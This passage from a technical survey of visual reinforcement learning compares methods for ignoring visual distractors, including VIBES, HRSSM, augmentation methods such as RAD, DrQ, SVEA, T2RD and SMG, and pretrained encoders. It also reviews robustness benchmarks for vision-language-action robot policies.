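Zhu and colleagues tested RePo on a real wheeled robot in a furnished room with two televisions playing random videos. After 15,000 steps, the robot reached its goal in 62.5% of attempts with RePo and in none with Dreamer. Zhu and colleagues do not claim invariance. An encoder trained on one kind of background can behave erratically on another, so they added a procedure that retrains only the encoder in the new setting. With this procedure, agents trained on plain backgrounds recovered nearly their full performance on video backgrounds within 50,000 steps. The adaptation was not zero-shot, because it required ten pairs of recordings with the same actions in both settings.

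Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, combine two other signals in HRSSM. They mask random blocks of pixels across several frames and train the encoder to give the masked frames the same representation as the complete ones. This loss compares representations, so the model never reconstructs the hidden pixels. A second loss trains distances between representations to match a bisimulation target, much as in DBC.

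Sun and colleagues argue that neither random masking nor a bisimulation loss is enough on its own. Masks may hide something the task needs, and the loss may fail to filter noise when the dynamics model is inaccurate. HRSSM beat most of its rivals with grey videos in the background but did slightly worse than RePo and DeepMDP at swinging up a pole. The researchers suspect that the masks sometimes covered the thin pole.

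### How VIBES works

VIBES (Variational Inference for Bisimulation-based Encoded States), the method of Freed and colleagues, also drops reconstruction. Its encoder reads the whole history of images and actions and outputs a representation sₜ. Training maximises the sum over time of

log p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) + log p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log p\*(sₜ | full history before t)

The first term is for reward prediction, and the second is for self-prediction, in which a dynamics model predicts the new representation. The third is for the adversary, which also predicts the new representation but has access to the full history.

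Suppose the representation records a ball's position but not its direction, and the ball moves one place left or right at each step. At best, the dynamics model can assign probability ½ to each of the two possible next positions, for a score of ln ½ ≈ −0.69. The adversary infers the direction from earlier images, predicts the next position with certainty and scores 0. The encoder can remove the resulting loss of 0.69 by also storing the direction.

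If the ball instead moved at random, both networks would score −0.69 and the difference would be zero. Without the adversary, training would push the encoder to discard information about the ball just because the ball is hard to predict. The subtraction removes this pressure, so training penalizes the encoder only for missing information.

Each update takes one training step on the encoder and world model, with the adversary's parameters fixed, and then one on the adversary. The adversary's learning rate is three times the encoder's so that its predictions stay close to the best it can make. The policy trains on imagined sequences, as in Dreamer.

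### Why sufficiency gives a bisimulation

Freed and colleagues prove that, with an ideal adversary, the objective equals

C − Δ − M

C is a constant. Δ is the information about the next representation and the reward that the history holds but the current representation lacks. M is the error of the dynamics and reward models. Neither Δ nor M can be negative, so both are zero in the best possible solution. The representation is then sufficient, meaning that the history adds nothing to it.

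Two histories with the same representation satisfy bisimulation, the relation behind DBC. The representation and the action determine the probability of each reward, so both histories lead to the same distribution of rewards under every action. They also lead to the same distribution of next representations. If histories are grouped by representation, both therefore lead to each group with the same probability. These are the two conditions for bisimulation, applied to histories instead of single states.

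VIBES can only approximate the ideal that the proof describes. Its encoder adds Gaussian noise, so any representation could come from any history, though usually with a very small probability. Exact sufficiency would therefore require every history to give the same rewards. Training instead reduces Δ as far as the encoder allows.

Like DeepMDP's losses, sufficiency does not force the encoder to discard anything, since giving every history its own group is a valid bisimulation. Only the channel's limited capacity pushes it to do so. VIBES represents each history with 50 numbers, scales their average values to a vector of length 1, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number. By the standard formula for a Gaussian channel, this carries at most about 190 bits per step, so storing background detail leaves less room for information about the task. Freed and colleagues' theory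 does not cover this capacity limit. The limit also favours keeping whatever helps to predict reward, which in training includes a spurious feature.

### Results with moving distractors

The main test, whose overall averages came up earlier, used the easy dynamic level of the Distracting Control Suite with all three distractors. Agents trained with four videos and then faced four others. The rivals included CoRe, a world model that learns by matching predicted representations to real ones. Freed and colleagues also tested VIBES without the adversary, and a version that kept the architecture but brought back reconstruction. These are the average returns, with CoRe's taken from an earlier paper:

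| Method | Mean | Ball in cup | Cartpole | Cheetah | Finger | Reacher-easy | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 844 | 696 | 489 | 670 | 930 | 574 |
| VIBES, no adversary | 606 | 593 | 658 | 436 | 469 | 925 | 556 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 591 | 651 | 454 | 688 | 598 | 611 |
| CoRe | 586 | 798 | 499 | 423 | 713 | 340 | 744 |
| VIBES, with reconstruction | 417 | 144 | 543 | 469 | 347 | 360 | 639 |
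| DreamerV3 | 277 | 103 | 339 | 309 | 33 | 332 | 547 |
| DBC | 68 | 99 | 119 | 62 | 10 | 89 | 29 |

Adding reconstruction back lowered scores by an average of 284 points, which is good evidence that the training objective matters, not just the network. But reconstruction made little difference on Cheetah, and on Walker the version that used it scored higher, though within the margin of error. Freed and colleagues do not establish when reconstruction remains competitive.

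More than half of VIBES's 102-point average lead over HRSSM comes from Reacher-easy, the only task on which the difference between them is statistically significant. Excluding that task, VIBES would average 655, HRSSM 599, and VIBES without the adversary 542.

Freed and colleagues suggest that other methods do poorly on Reacher-easy because its target moves to a new place each episode and does not respond to the arm. Methods that focus on what the agent controls may leave out the target, as inverse dynamics does with a goal marker, whereas VIBES has to keep it to predict the reward. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the version with reconstruction learned to predict the same rewards and scored only 360, although its results varied widely between runs. The adversary does not explain the difference either, since VIBES did just as well on this task without it.

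The encoder appeared to ignore the background there. When the researchers retrieved the stored images whose representations were closest to that of a given image, the backgrounds and robot colours differed, but the arm was in the same position relative to the target. Sometimes the arm and target were rotated together. This rotation does not change the best actions, so the encoder had dropped even orientation, a real feature of the scene that the task does not need.

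The adversary helped most on the ball-in-cup task, where removing it lowered the score by 251 points. Freed and colleagues expect the adversary to matter less when the physics is deterministic and the images show everything relevant, because its term is then a constant. The simulator is deterministic, but distractors can hide the robot, so the images may not show everything relevant.

VIBES also works on observations that are not images. On a simulated snake with 100 links, observed as a list of 401 numbers, it learned faster and earned more reward than both DreamerV3 and the version with reconstruction.

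### A larger model that remembers the room

The same paper contains evidence that invariance is not always necessary. Its second benchmark, Realistic ManiSkill, comes from Zhu and colleagues. A simulated robot arm has to lift a cube or turn a tap in front of images of real indoor scenes. There are 88 scenes, and each stays fixed for a whole episode. These are the average returns, with HRSSM's taken from Sun and colleagues:

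| Method | Learned parameters | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, larger | 10.5 million | 607 | 851 |
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 | 757 |
| VIBES, no adversary | 1.4 million | 509 | 365 |
| DreamerV3, smaller | 0.7 million | 435 | 105 |
| HRSSM | 11.0 million | 284 | 278 |

The larger DreamerV3 scored higher than VIBES on both tasks, though neither difference was statistically significant. It had about three times the parameters and about twice as much experience in the environment for the same number of training updates.

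VIBES succeeded even though its representation was not fully invariant to the room. Freed and colleagues took each frame's representation and found the five nearest ones from other episodes. On Lift Cube, 41% of DreamerV3's neighbours showed the same room as the original frame, compared with 8% for VIBES. On Turn Faucet, the figures were 41% and 6%. An encoder unaffected by the room would score about 1%. Identifying one of 88 rooms takes fewer than 7 bits, which fits easily into VIBES's representation.

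DreamerV3 could therefore represent the room in detail and still learn the task. Its smaller version scored only 105 on Turn Faucet, which suggests that the additional capacity mattered, as it did in Fu and colleagues' 2021 experiment. A large model can learn 88 still scenes along with the task. Videos that keep changing behind a moving camera take more capacity to model, and the same large DreamerV3 averaged only 277 in that setting.

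The manipulation test also drew its rooms from the same set of 88 in training and evaluation. Because the test was in-distribution, it does not show whether DreamerV3 would work in an unfamiliar kitchen. An encoder that groups observations by room seems more likely to have trouble there, but this is untested.

These results also cast doubt on earlier comparisons. Sun and colleagues reported a return of 138 for DreamerV3 on Turn Faucet using an unofficial implementation, while Freed and colleagues obtained 851 with the official one. The extra experience may explain part of the difference, but some of the apparent advantage of methods without reconstruction may have come from comparing them with a weak implementation of DreamerV3.

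### The price of fitting one reward

An encoder that keeps only what one reward depends on may be useless for another. If VIBES learns to lift a cube, its representation can leave out the tap, and an agent that later has to turn the tap must learn a new representation. Freed and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, as do Zhu and colleagues for RePo. They suggest training the model to predict several rewards at once, which helps only if someone can list the tasks in advance.

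By contrast, Dreamer 4 (2025) learns a general representation from large amounts of unlabeled video. This representation can serve many tasks, but learning it requires far more data and a much larger model. Because Dreamer 4 learns from recorded human play instead of its own trial and error, Freed and colleagues did not test VIBES against it.

Two recent methods offer a compromise. One, *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026), keeps Dreamer 4's general image encoder frozen and trains a second stage that sorts the encoder's output into four groups, according to whether the agent controls a feature and whether that feature affects reward. On tasks without distractors, this raised the normalised score by 14%, to 0.199. Changing the background mainly affected the groups that are not relevant to reward. In principle, a new reward would require retraining only the second stage.

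StarWM reconstructs the whole image but includes only part of it in the world model. An attention module learns which parts of the image respond to actions or change predictably, and only those parts enter the model. A separate network reconstructs the rest, which the agent ignores. The basic version needs no reward, so one model could serve several tasks. It scored higher than all the other methods when the background frames came in random order. With ordinary background videos, whose motion is also predictable, it needed a reward signal to match the best methods that do not use reconstruction. The reward also helped it follow objects that matter to the task but that the agent does not move.

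## Image augmentation and pretrained vision as rival remedies

In image augmentation, the designer decides what is irrelevant, whereas the methods described so far leave the learner to work it out. The training program alters the agent's images, for example by shifting or recolouring them, and trains the agent to treat each altered image like the original. Another shortcut is to use an encoder already trained on millions of varied pictures. Both are easy to add to an existing agent and do well on the standard tests, although those tests often change the same things that the designer chose to vary.

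### Invariance chosen by hand

Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, give the condition that a safe alteration has to meet. If f(s, ν) is the image s after an alteration with random settings ν, then

Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a) for every image s, action a and setting ν

where Q is the expected return, as before. This is an assumption about the task, and nothing in the training checks it.

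Suppose a designer randomly recolours the room behind each fruit in the recorded images and keeps the recorded reward. Half of the oranges now appear in red rooms, so room colour no longer predicts reward and the agent has to use the fruit. This works even if the correlation between room colour and reward had no exceptions in the original experience, whereas CMID and the methods that compare environments need a correlation that sometimes fails. But the designer has to know that the room is the problem, and the program has to recolour the wall without changing the fruit.

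The condition fails when an alteration changes something the task depends on. Suppose driving on is worth 1 at a green traffic light and −1 at a red one, and the two are equally common. If random recolouring makes the lights indistinguishable, the value estimate with the smallest squared error is 0 for both. Kostrikov and colleagues note that flips and rotations, which are harmless when a network only has to identify an object, would often change the reward in a control task. For instance, a mirrored road requires steering the opposite way.

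Robotics has a related technique, domain randomisation, which varies the simulator instead of the finished image. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) cites earlier work by Josh Tobin and colleagues, in which random visual changes in a simulator helped a network locate objects in the real world. A simulator can move a lamp, a camera or an object and then compute the correct image and reward. In CoinRun, shifting or recolouring a frame does not separate the coin from the end wall, but moving the coin within the level does. But someone has to build the simulator and choose what varies in it.

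### Small shifts: RAD and DrQ

Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, showed how much an agent can gain just from altering its training images. Their method, RAD, randomly alters the images in each training batch without changing the learning algorithm. When the agent receives several frames at once, RAD alters them all in the same way, because otherwise a random shift would look like movement. They tried ten alterations, including cropping, rotation, blacking out a patch, and random convolution, which passes the image through a random filter that changes colours and textures but mostly preserves shapes.

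On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, SAC averaged 218 after 500,000 steps when it learned from images. Adding RAD raised the average to 898, almost the same as the 902 for a SAC agent that received the true joint positions and velocities. The researchers compared image alterations on a walking task, and cropping helped most. In further tests, hiding the picture's edges had little effect, so they attributed the benefit to the shift in the picture's position. The test images looked like the training images, so these scores show faster learning but don't measure how well the agent handles new nuisance factors.

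Kostrikov and colleagues attribute the problem that shifts solve to overfitting. They trained SAC with five image encoders of between 220,000 and 2.4 million parameters, and the larger encoders did worse. With random shifts of up to four pixels, all five performed about equally well. Their method, DrQ, also averages over shifts. The critic's target is

y = r + γ × (1/K) Σₖ Q(f(s′, νₖ), aₖ)

which uses K shifted copies of the next image, and the critic fits M shifted copies of the present image to that target. K and M were both 2 in the main control experiments. With both set to 1, DrQ is nearly identical to RAD. Such shifts soon became routine, and *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) describes augmentation as an essential component of several recent algorithms.

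### Why strong alterations destabilise value learning

Training on images shifted by four pixels does not prepare an agent for a new background. Stronger augmentations might, but they often slow learning or make it diverge. Hansen and colleagues identify two causes of these problems.

One problem with image augmentation is that it can make the critic's targets unstable. Suppose a step pays no reward, γ is 0.99 and the next state's true value is 10. If the critic values the next image at 6 under one recolouring and 14 under another, the target for the same step is 5.94 with the first and 13.86 with the second. The critic learns from these targets, and its errors then enter the targets for earlier states.

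The other cause is over-regularisation. A critic that trains only on heavily altered images has to handle all their variation before it has learned the task in plain images. The altered images dominate its updates, and its value estimates become less accurate for both altered and plain images.

SVEA, the method that Hansen and colleagues propose, makes three changes:

- It computes the target y from the unaltered next image.
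- The critic fits the original and the altered version of the present image to that one target, with the loss ½(Q(s, a) − y)² + ½(Q(f(s, ν), a) − y)².
- The actor trains only on unaltered images. It shares the critic's encoder, so it still benefits from whatever robustness the encoder acquires.

In the example above, if the critic values the unaltered next image correctly, both versions of the current image always get a target of 9.9.

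Hansen and colleagues compared SVEA with DrQ on five tasks under six image augmentations, and SVEA learned faster in 27 of the 30 cases. On a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube to a target, DrQ succeeded 76% of the time in the training environment, but 13% once they added random convolution. SVEA with the same augmentation reached 72%. Across 25 test environments with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions, SVEA succeeded 48% of the time, DrQ 26%, and DrQ with random convolution 12%.

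### When the training changes resemble the test

Much of the evidence for augmentation comes from the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. Agents train in one fixed setting and are then tested zero-shot with changed colours or video backgrounds. In the hard video test, the floor and the robot's shadow disappear too.

Hansen and colleagues tested SVEA with two alterations, random convolution and random overlay, which blends the image with an unrelated photograph. With new colours, random convolution averaged 895 and random overlay 889. On the easier video test, they averaged 687 and 848. A blended photograph looks rather like a video background, so the agent trained with random overlay had already seen something close to the test. The video tests are out of distribution in that the particular videos were new, but the designer had already supplied the type of change in training.

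*RL-ViGen* (2023) responded to such narrow testing with a benchmark that covers a broader range of tasks and visual changes. No algorithm of that time performed well across all its tasks and types of change.

### T2RD: splitting content from style

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, call this dependence on one alteration generalisation bias. Their method, T2RD, chooses between random convolution and random overlay with equal probability for each batch. It also splits the representation into content μ and style ε, each made up of 100 numbers, and gives the policy only μ.

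An encoder processes the altered image and produces μ′, while a slowly updated copy of it processes the original and produces μ and ε. Training adds three losses to SAC's own:

- **Consistency:** ‖μ′ − μ‖², which is low when the content is the same in both images.
- **Cross-reconstruction:** ‖z − d(μ′, ε)‖², where z is the original image's full representation and d is a small network that tries to rebuild it from the altered image's content and the original's style.
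- **Dynamics prediction:** the squared error in predicting the original next image's content from μ′ and the action.

Suppose the original shows a robot against a grey wall and the altered version shows the same pose against a beach. To rebuild the original, d needs the pose and the grey wall. If μ′ also contains the beach, it conflicts with the style part, and Wang and colleagues expect this conflict to raise the error. However, d could learn to ignore the beach, so the consistency loss probably provides most of the pressure to remove it. The style part could also store the pose, and then d would not need μ′. In that case, the reward and the dynamics loss would have to keep the pose in μ.

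The dynamics loss is also meant to remove content irrelevant to the task, such as the robot's shadow. But a shadow moves with the robot and is easy to predict, so the loss does little to make the encoder discard it. Self-prediction in DeepMDP has the same problem. Wang and colleagues also derive an error bound from bisimulation, but the bound assumes that distances between contents already approximate the bisimulation metric.

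They compared T2RD with nine other methods. Two did especially well on the hard video test. SGQN uses saliency maps to find the pixels on which the critic's estimates should depend, and PIE-G uses an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These are the average returns over five tasks:

| Method | New colours | Video, easy | Video, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 603 | 578 | 129 |
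| SVEA, random overlay | 889 | 848 | 470 |
| PIE-G | 896 | 835 | 680 |
| SGQN | 845 | 897 | 748 |
| T2RD | 924 | 900 | 703 |

T2RD scored best in 9 of the 15 tests, but SGQN had the higher average on hard videos. On two robot-arm tasks with new background colours and textures, T2RD came first in 7 of 8 test environments.

A good part of T2RD's advantage comes from its mixture of two image alterations, random overlay and random convolution. On the finger-spinning task with hard videos, it scored 833 with both, 464 with overlay alone and 227 with convolution alone. When Wang and colleagues gave SVEA the same mixture, its score on that task rose from 335 to 650. On cartpole, SVEA rose from 393 to 592, against 725 for T2RD. The mixture closed about three fifths of the gap between SVEA and T2RD on both tasks, and T2RD's split into content and style may account for the rest. But the mixture lowered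 SGQN's score on the finger task from 822 to 746.

### SMG: a mask for the foreground

*Focus On What Matters* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) separates the image itself into foreground and background. Its method, SMG, uses an encoder and decoder for each, and a learned mask combines the two outputs into a reconstruction of the whole image, as in TIA. A further loss keeps the foreground's share of the pixels close to a value the designer sets, which stops the mask from covering everything. Another trains the foreground representation so that the agent's action can be predicted from it, as in inverse dynamics.

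SMG also uses the mask to augment images, keeping the pixels inside the mask and replacing everything else with a random picture. The foreground model learns to extract the same robot from the original and altered images, and the critic learns to give them the same value. Zhang and colleagues write that this alteration simulates the video backgrounds used in the test.

With hard videos, SMG averaged 764 on cartpole and 910 on finger-spinning, compared with 599 and 710 for SGQN, the best of the six other methods. On a task where a robot arm puts a peg in a box, SMG scored 237 in training and between 219 and 237 in five settings with new backgrounds and table textures. It averaged 234 over all six settings, twice the score of the next-best method.

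When the researchers removed one loss at a time, performance on hard videos fell most, by 56% on average, without the loss that makes the critic give both versions the same value. This loss is essentially SVEA's principle. Removing any of the other four losses they tested reduced performance by between 15% and 30%. Separating the foreground therefore seems to help, but the invariance that the designer imposed on the values mattered more.

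SMG's published scores on hard videos are higher than T2RD's on all four tasks that the studies share. But Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with SMG, and the set-ups differed enough that SGQN scored 710 on finger-spinning in one study and 822 in the other. Zhang and colleagues expect SMG to do worse in scenes with many relevant objects, such as a street full of pedestrians, and they leave moving cameras to future work.

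### When colour matters

RAD's results on computer games show what happens when a designer guesses wrong. Laskin and colleagues trained PPO agents on 200 levels of two games, BigFish and StarPilot, and tested them on new levels:

| Alteration | BigFish | StarPilot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Random crop | 6.7 | 24.3 |
| Blacked-out patches | 3.3 | 24.5 |
| Colour jitter | 1.5 | 20.6 |
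| Random convolution | 1.2 | 11.0 |

Random convolution cut the BigFish score by almost three quarters, perhaps because the agents need colour and texture to tell objects apart. In a version of CoinRun where the test levels had unfamiliar visual themes, random convolution and colour jitter helped more than cropping, the reverse of the BigFish result. The designer could not have predicted the best alteration from the algorithm or the network. Trying each one on the test levels would identify it, but an agent facing an unknown environment has no such levels.

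T2RD separates content from style, but the difficulty remains because it learns what counts as style from the same hand-chosen alterations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard crucial information when the task depends on style, such as when a robot must navigate by ground texture.

This objection is weaker in a narrow setting. A factory engineer may know that lighting will change and that colour never matters. Altering the training images accordingly then takes almost no effort, and the evidence for doing so is strong. The objection is stronger when nobody has noticed the spurious feature, as with the coin at the end of the level.

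### Pretrained encoders and learning from scratch

Millions of photographs cover many colours, backgrounds and kinds of lighting, so nobody has to list these variations for each new task when the encoder has been trained on such a collection. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this helps agents that learn a world model. They put frozen pretrained encoders into two such agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 (which plans in its learned model), and trained one linear layer to connect each encoder to the agent. The encoders included DINOv2 and CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with their captions.

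The ten tasks covered simulated movement, robot manipulation and a game about collecting objects. The agents trained on 80% of the variations, such as colours, sizes or object positions, and were tested on the rest. In most cases, an encoder that learned from scratch with the agent needed no more experience than the pretrained encoders, and on average it did better on the unseen variations. It even beat autoencoders pretrained on images of the tasks themselves.

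Schneider and colleagues suspect that pretrained encoders lack information about reward. In a pendulum task, agents whose models predicted reward badly also tended to perform badly (a correlation of −0.66), whereas errors in predicting the next state correlated only weakly with performance (−0.22). Among the pretrained encoders, those trained on more diverse data generalised better.

In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) argue that these tests were too mild. Colours and positions had varied in training, so the agents had already learned to cope with such variation. Jones and colleagues therefore added hard shifts, which change something that had stayed constant throughout training. They used DreamerV3 with either its usual encoder, DINOv2 or CLIP.

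In one task, a robot arm with a camera on its wrist had to pick up an object from a table. With new objects in new positions, the encoder trained from scratch did best, as Schneider and colleagues had found. With a darker wooden table, the return of the agent using that encoder fell by 106%, to below that of an agent acting at random, and the arm tended to turn its camera away from the table. With a DINOv2 encoder in which only the last quarter of the layers had adapted to the task, the return fell by 28%.

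In the other task, taken from *RL-ViGen*, an agent trained to drive a car in clear weather had to drive in fog, rain and darkness. The agent with an encoder trained from scratch lost 79% of its return in the milder conditions and 87% in the harsher ones. The agent with a frozen DINOv2 encoder lost 6% and 33%.

Adapting the whole pretrained encoder to the task undid much of this benefit, and such agents collapsed under the hardest shifts. Their accuracy at classifying ordinary photographs also dropped sharply, which shows that they had forgotten much of their pretraining. The score of DARLA's A3C agent similarly collapsed when its encoder adapted to reward. Adapting only the last quarter of the layers gave the highest return under the hardest shift in three of four comparisons.

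The two studies are compatible. An agent can learn from its own experience to ignore a factor that varies in training. When the factor stays constant, as in Luo and colleagues' tests with a single still background, the agent's experience contains no evidence that the factor is irrelevant, but that evidence can come from pretraining on data from outside the task.

Jones and colleagues trained each agent only three times, and the pretrained encoders were much larger than the standard one (21 and 88 million parameters, against 5 million). They also did not train an agent from scratch on augmented images for comparison. In the table above, SVEA did slightly better than PIE-G on easy videos and much worse on hard ones, so the better remedy may depend on how well the augmentations match the test.

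### Large robot policies under changed cameras and lighting

Pretrained vision is now also part of vision-language-action models, large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most of them, including Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7, learn by imitation, so the results below are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei and colleagues (2025) tested such policies on altered versions of LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. According to *See What Matters* (2026), the benchmark has 10,030 tasks and varies seven factors, including camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, lighting and background. Success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, and the policies were extremely sensitive to camera viewpoint and starting position.

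Newer policies cope well with lighting and background. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports results for the policy ABot-M0, which had no extra training for the altered tasks. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) introduces MCF-Proto, and *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces w²VLA, which keeps its pretrained vision-language model frozen. Their success rates were:

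| Policy | New lighting | New background | New camera position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABot-M0 | 94.9% | 94.1% | 65.7% |
| MCF-Proto | 98.3% | 93.3% | 69.7% |
| w²VLA | 87.0% | 87.5% | 9.8% |

*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) found a similar pattern for GR00T-N1.7. As the camera moved further from its usual position, the model's success rate fell from 63% to 46% and then 29%, but it stayed between 61% and 67% across three levels of brightness change.

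Moving the camera, unlike repainting a wall, changes the relation between what the policy sees and how the arm has to move. An object on the left of the picture may now be straight ahead of the robot. The policy has to work out where the object is relative to the arm, so it can't simply ignore the change. MCF-Proto is meant to make this easier by describing movements relative to the current scene instead of in fixed coordinates. Its largest gains were under changes to the camera and the robot's starting position.

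*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine policies under hardware changes such as a different table height, a shifted camera or motors that respond more strongly. Combined success fell from 93% to 77% at medium severity and 51% at the highest. Training on visual changes did not help with faults that left the images unchanged, so here too the designer's choice of variation limited what the policy could handle.

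None of these tests deliberately reverses a correlation from training, but Fei and colleagues found something close to a spurious feature. Rewording the instructions had little effect on the policies, and further experiments showed that they tended to ignore the instructions completely. This may be because the policies could usually identify the task in training from the scene alone, much as a blue room was enough to identify an orange. As in CoinRun, better vision alone would not correct this.
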